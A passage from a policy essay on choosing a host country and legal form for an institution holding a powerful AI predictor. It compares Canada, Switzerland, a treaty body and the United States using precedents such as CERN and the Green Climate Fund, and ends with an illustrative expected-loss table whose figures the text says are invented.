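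Geneva won the competition to host CERN. CERN's *Where to build?* attributes the choice to Geneva's central location, Switzerland's neutrality during the war, and the international organizations already in the city. Genève internationale's *CERN* adds that the Swiss offer arrived first. Copenhagen, a losing candidate, hosted CERN's theorists while the Geneva site was being prepared.

Local communists then forced a cantonal referendum, arguing that a nuclear laboratory would endanger the city and Swiss neutrality. In June 1953 voters backed the laboratory by 16,539 to 7,332, or 69%. Opponents of a custodian whose predictor could help design poisons would have a better argument than opponents of a particle accelerator had. The custodian should want any such vote to happen before it ships its machines, when losing would delay it by only some months.

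CERN's founders chose Geneva before they signed their own treaty, and construction began in 1954, a year before Switzerland signed the host agreement. With building already under way, CERN could hardly have threatened to move to Copenhagen. This did no harm, because Switzerland wanted the laboratory. A custodian that needs unusual clauses about servers and compelled use should not count on the same goodwill, and should get its host agreement signed before it starts building.

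The Green Climate Fund, which pays for climate projects in poorer countries, held a more formal contest. The think tank IISD (2012) reported that Germany, Mexico, Namibia, Poland, South Korea and Switzerland had submitted bids by April 2012. The criteria covered the legal status, immunities, money and offices that each country could offer. The fund's board set up a committee to judge the bids against these criteria, according to The Financial Express' *An overview of the Green Climate Fund*.

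The board then voted by secret ballot in October 2012. Devex's *South Korea wins Green Climate Fund now comes the hard part* describes five rounds, each eliminating the country with the fewest votes. Songdo, a new district of Incheon, South Korea, beat Geneva, Bonn and the other candidates. The Green Climate Fund's official record, *Selection of the host country of the Fund* (2012), records only that the board decided "by consensus".

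South Korea had several advantages that had little to do with law. It had pledged $40 million, and the board was meeting in Songdo itself, where the country's president came to lobby. Climate Home News' *South Korea selected to host Green Climate Fund* reports that the United States favoured the Korean bid and wanted some distance between the fund and the UN climate secretariat in Bonn. China also backed South Korea.

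This result suggests that a host country may not need to be neutral to satisfy both great powers. South Korea is an American ally with American troops on its soil, and China still preferred it to Switzerland. But neither power had much reason to fear what the other might do with a climate fund. China would probably scrutinize the host of a powerful predictor much more closely.

Chance can also decide a vote. In November 2017, European ministers split evenly between Amsterdam and Milan as the new home of the European Medicines Agency, and chose Amsterdam by drawing lots. If a custodian's founders hold a vote, they should first exclude any country whose terms they could not accept. They could require each bidder to attach a signed draft of the host agreement, and keep the runner-up in reserve until the winner has ratified its draft.

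### What AI proposals say about location

Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist, first publicly proposed a "CERN for AI" at a 2017 summit in Geneva, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP). Many people have since proposed versions of it and argued at length about its purpose, budget and voting rules, but none of the main proposals compares possible host countries in depth.

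*CERN for AI*, published in 2024 by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, lists what a site needs but does not say which countries would be best. Researchers want good transport links and a lively international city with other AI experts. Machines need space, fast connections and a steady supply of clean power. The people and the machines can be far apart, so CFG proposes one hub for people and between one and five campuses for computing.

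The think tank's later plan, by Petropoulos and colleagues, is more specific about legal form and recommends a joint undertaking, a body that the European Union creates under its own treaty to run research with companies and other countries. The EU's joint undertaking for supercomputers started work ten months after it was proposed, whereas Petropoulos and colleagues expect a new treaty organization to take years. Canada, Switzerland and Britain would be founding members, and countries that hosted the hubs might pay extra. Canada and Switzerland could help to run the body, but EU law would govern it and its headquarters would almost certainly be in an EU country.

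Switzerland might not be a member of Europe's planned "CERN for AI". In early 2025 a European Commission spokeswoman said the EU's AI plans were "normally" for EU countries and the comparison with CERN was symbolic, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'*. The Swiss communications ministry said it was discussing neither membership nor hosting. Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations was more hopeful, because Brussels had not yet fixed any locations. Either way, the plan was for a network of hubs with no single headquarters.

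Many European AI researchers dislike that plan. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, Hoos and Irgens argue that CERN succeeded because it had a treaty, purely public money and one physical centre, and that the Commission's scattered supercomputers lack all three. They want a coalition of EU members and "like-minded countries" to found a real equivalent of CERN, but they do not say where it should be. Bengio himself was among the first to sign *A Manifesto for the creation of a European Center for AI*, a separate call by Contucci, Parisi and colleagues.

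*A Politically Neutral Hub for AI Research*, by Fischer and Wenger in Zurich, comes closest to making a case for a particular country. It proposes a hub in Switzerland, citing the country's technical universities, technology companies and experience as a go-between. According to Swissinfo, Fischer has also cited the UN's European headquarters in Geneva as a reason to find Switzerland credible. Switzerland has since launched ICAIN, a network that pools computing power, data and researchers from several countries. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes ICAIN as decentralized, so it doesn't need the kind of headquarters that a custodian would.

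Geneva will host the next global AI summit on June 21 and 22, 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) names Fabiola Gianotti, who ran CERN until 2025, as the government's delegate. The announced aims are prosperity and trustworthy AI, and the Swiss Federal Council puts the cost at about 6 million francs. Neither announcement mentions a permanent AI institution, but the summit could still save years for a custodian that wanted to move to Geneva. Swiss law requires international recognition, and a paragraph in the closing declaration asking the custodian to do a public task might count.

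### Proposals for a project led by the United States

Other writers start from American power. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and Western AI companies. He thinks CERN is a poor model because advanced AI is far more useful to armies than particle physics, and he calls a joint project with China "neither feasible nor desirable". He prefers the model of the F-35 fighter jet, for which allies share the cost and get tiered access according to what they pay.

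Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes in more detail how allies might restrain the United States. It uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project would have nine founding members, including Canada and Germany but not Switzerland. The United States would hold half of the data centres and 52% of the votes, enough to decide everyday questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing the weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

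To stop the United States from taking over, every founder's leaders would have access to kill switches for the data centres, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights. Six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. Like any split key, this protects only stored weights, so American officials could still copy the model while it runs at a data centre in Texas. The kill switches would also create a problem if any founder could use them alone, because each of the nine governments could then shut down the project.

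In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving development to companies with shareholders from all over the world. The host government would promise not to nationalize them or force foreigners to sell their shares. Some of the data centres would be abroad, where other governments could seize them if the host broke its promise. Bostrom calls this model "geographically neutral", though most of his examples are American. It seems less neutral than he suggests, because it relies on courts that will protect property against their own government, and not every country capable of hosting AGI development has such courts.

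A custodian has no shares to sell, but it could borrow the idea behind Bostrom's model by having, say, ten governments each pay for part of the machines. A host that seized the machines would then be taking property from all ten. Few of them would go to court, but the host would have to expect all ten to complain.

### Power, chips, talent and money

Practical needs can decide the choice of host before law does, but how much they matter depends on what the institution is for. CFG estimated in 2024 that a European laboratory able to compete with the leading companies would cost €31.5 billion over three years and need 470 megawatts for its computing equipment. Belfield describes a data centre for a single training run around 2030 that would use five gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. The hypothetical custodian needs about three megawatts to run a predictor it already has.

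Chips account for €13 billion of CFG's estimate and electricity for only €1.5 billion, or about 5%, so moving to a country where power cost half as much would save less than 3%. Whether the grid can supply the power and whether anyone can refuse to connect the site matter much more. Québec has plentiful hydroelectricity, but in 2023 it began requiring government approval for new connections of five megawatts or more. The custodian's present machines would stay under that limit, but a training site would not, so a provincial minister could block it without issuing any order about AI. Switzerland has hydroelectric and nuclear plants but often imports electricity in winter, when a shortage would be most likely.

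The United States is the safest host for access to chips, because the custodian would need no export licence to buy them. Canada has usually had easier access than Switzerland, but the US government has changed its export rules too often for anyone to plan ten years around them.

A study that CFG cites found 55% of the top AI talent in the United States and Britain. Petropoulos and colleagues count Toronto and Zurich among the major centres and single out Mila in Montréal. An institution with 200 employees could recruit enough people in any of these cities. It may have more trouble persuading its current engineers to move. A custodian that lost 30 of its best people by leaving Montréal might gain little from a better host agreement elsewhere.

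Canada has the financial advantage for now, since Ottawa and Berlin have offered LawZero up to C$300 million. That would fund a custodian for several years but is less than a hundredth of what CFG wants for its laboratory. A project that plans to train the largest models therefore has strong practical reasons to look to the United States, while a custodian that mainly runs such a model can choose its seat on legal and political grounds.

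### Staying in Montréal

The best argument for Canada is that the custodian is already there, with its staff, funders and machines, so it can spend the next three years on security instead of diplomacy. Canadian courts are independent, and Canada's allies share warnings with it about Russian and Chinese spies. The United States also has less reason to cut off a laboratory in a country it trusts.

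An ordinary Canadian nonprofit has no legal immunity, and Canada's intelligence agencies work so closely with American ones that a user in Shanghai might see little difference between a custodian in Montréal and one in Boston. The custodian could gain immunity by becoming an intergovernmental organization with Canada and Germany as members, but that would not change Canada's alliances.

### Moving to Geneva

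Switzerland has long experience of leaving institutions alone, and its law can protect even bodies not created by treaty. It belongs to no military alliance, and China and the United States still use Geneva for talks. If the custodian wants Chinese and American users to trust it equally, Switzerland starts with the best reputation of the seats considered here.

But the protection comes only with recognition, which the custodian might wait years for and never get. Even a recognized custodian could not be sure that Switzerland would withstand the kind of American pressure it gave in to over UBS.

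### Founding a treaty organization

A treaty gives the custodian protections that no single government can change. Members can commit money for years at a time, and a host that broke its promises would offend all of them. Hoos and Irgens also value a treaty organization's independence from companies, which matters because the custodian's suppliers would like to know what its users are asking.

A custodian created by treaty would still have to keep its servers in some country, whose police could reach them more easily than any other member's could. The founders would therefore still have to choose between Canada, Switzerland and the other candidates, and sign a host agreement with the country they chose. The custodian would also answer to several governments instead of one. Those governments could vote to shut out a country's scientists, as CERN's members did. A treaty also might not protect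 the custodian from outside pressure, since the International Criminal Court's treaty did not protect it from American sanctions.

The delay that worries Petropoulos and colleagues matters less to a custodian, because it could operate as a nonprofit while governments negotiate. Its founders would have to write into its statutes how the weights will pass to the treaty organization. Otherwise its board might choose to stay independent.

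### Accepting an American seat

The United States can already stop the custodian's work from outside by cutting off its access to chips, software and dollars. The argument for hosting the custodian there is that if it is subject to this power wherever it goes, it might as well get the best protection against theft, the most engineers and priority access to chips in return.

The argument is partly right, but the US government can stop a foreign custodian more easily than take it over. If the custodian were in the United States, the government could order it to put American military work first, or forbid it to serve foreigners, as it did with one of Anthropic's models. Allies with kill switches could object, but they could protect the custodian's independence only by destroying the service.

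China, the other great power, has many engineers and ample electricity. But a custodian there could not contest an order before an independent judge, and American export controls restrict the chips it could use.

### Conditions that rule out a seat

Before anyone compares scores, some faults should remove a country from the list, because no advantage elsewhere can make up for them. A founder should drop a seat if:

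- the custodian could not challenge an order before a judge whom the government does not control;
- the host refuses any binding limit on its power to make the custodian run, alter or withhold the model;
- the host already forbids the custodian to serve people it exists to serve;
- the host would not let staff and an encrypted backup leave;
- a foreign army is likely to attack the country;
- the site could not get enough power and chips to keep the service running.

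China fails the test about judges. The United States fails the test about users if the custodian means to serve laboratories in Shanghai, but may pass if the custodian is meant only for allies. The invented custodian fails too, because Canadian law sets no binding limit on orders to use an ordinary nonprofit's system. It could pass by changing its legal form or persuading Parliament to write a special law. Scoring all four seats is still worthwhile, if only to see how much a founder gives up by insisting on these conditions.

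### A score with invented numbers

Suppose a board estimates the chance of three events over ten years: compulsion, a cut-off by sanctions or export controls, and theft of the weights. It multiplies each chance by the harm the event would do and adds the results to get the expected loss. Every figure in the table is invented. The board rates the harm of compulsion at 100 and that of a cut-off at 40, because a custodian can recover from a cut-off.

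| Seat | Compulsion | Cut-off | Theft | Loss if theft costs 100 | Loss if theft costs 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian nonprofit | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 71 | 106 |
| Recognized Swiss body | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 67 | 107 |
| Treaty organization in Switzerland | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 60 | 100 |
| United States | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 72 | 92 |

For the treaty organization, the first loss is 0.08 × 100 + 0.30 × 40 + 0.40 × 100 = 60, the lowest of the four. The United States comes last, at 72. But if the board judges a theft to be worse and sets its loss at 200, the United States comes first, at 92, even though nothing about the countries has changed.

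If T is the harm from a theft, the expected loss is 20 + 0.40T for the treaty organization and 52 + 0.20T for the United States, and the two are equal when T is 160. A board that believes the probabilities and thinks a stolen copy would be more than 1.6 times as bad as a government order should therefore prefer the United States.

### What the score depends on

People will disagree about how harmful these outcomes are partly because they fear different governments. A Canadian official might mind an American order less than a Chinese one. If the board rates the harm of American compulsion below 76, the United States scores best even when theft is rated at only 100. A scientist in Shanghai using the same probabilities might rate American compulsion at 200. With theft also at 200, the American seat would then score 142, far worse than any other.

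The scientist in Shanghai would also object to the theft column. The American figure is low partly because the United States does not need to steal from an institution it can command. American spies copying the weights in Geneva would be classed as theft, and American officials demanding them in Boston as compulsion, although the two are nearly the same to a user who fears the American government.

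Secrecy may not stay valuable either. If somebody published an equally good predictor, a stolen copy would be worth almost nothing. When theft is counted as zero, the losses are 36 for the Canadian nonprofit, 27 for the Swiss body, 20 for the treaty organization and 52 for the United States. The United States is therefore an attractive host only while the weights are both scarce and dangerous.

The loss from a cut-off could also exceed 40. If the custodian had no spare chips and its users had no alternative, the board might set the loss at 100. The United States would then rank above the treaty organization even with the loss from theft at 100. The two tie when the loss from a cut-off is 88. Stocking spares and replacing American software would reduce this loss and be cheaper than moving to another country.

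The table also omits an option, because it compares countries and legal forms at the same time. Suppose that Canada and Germany founded a treaty organization in Montréal. It might keep the Canadian figures for cut-off and theft, while its chance of compulsion fell from 0.30 to, say, 0.12. It would then score 53 with theft at 100 and 88 with theft at 200, better than all four seats in the table in both cases. The United States would overtake it only with theft above about 227. This result depends on the figure of 0.12, which is another guess. At 0.19, the Montréal organization would only tie with the Swiss one with theft at 100. The result still suggests that a custodian might gain more by changing its legal form than by changing its country.

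None of these probabilities deserves much confidence. Only 12 points separate the best seat from the worst when the harm from theft is set at 100, and raising the estimated chance of theft in Switzerland from 0.40 to 0.52 would close the gap. Nobody can estimate the chance of a secret theft over ten years that precisely. The calculation is more useful for finding out what a board disagrees about. If two members rank the seats differently, they can check whether they disagree about the chance of an American order or about how much one would matter. A lawyer could help with only the first question. Members should write down how much harm they assign to each outcome before any country makes an offer, because it is easy to decide that theft matters less once a government has promised a building.
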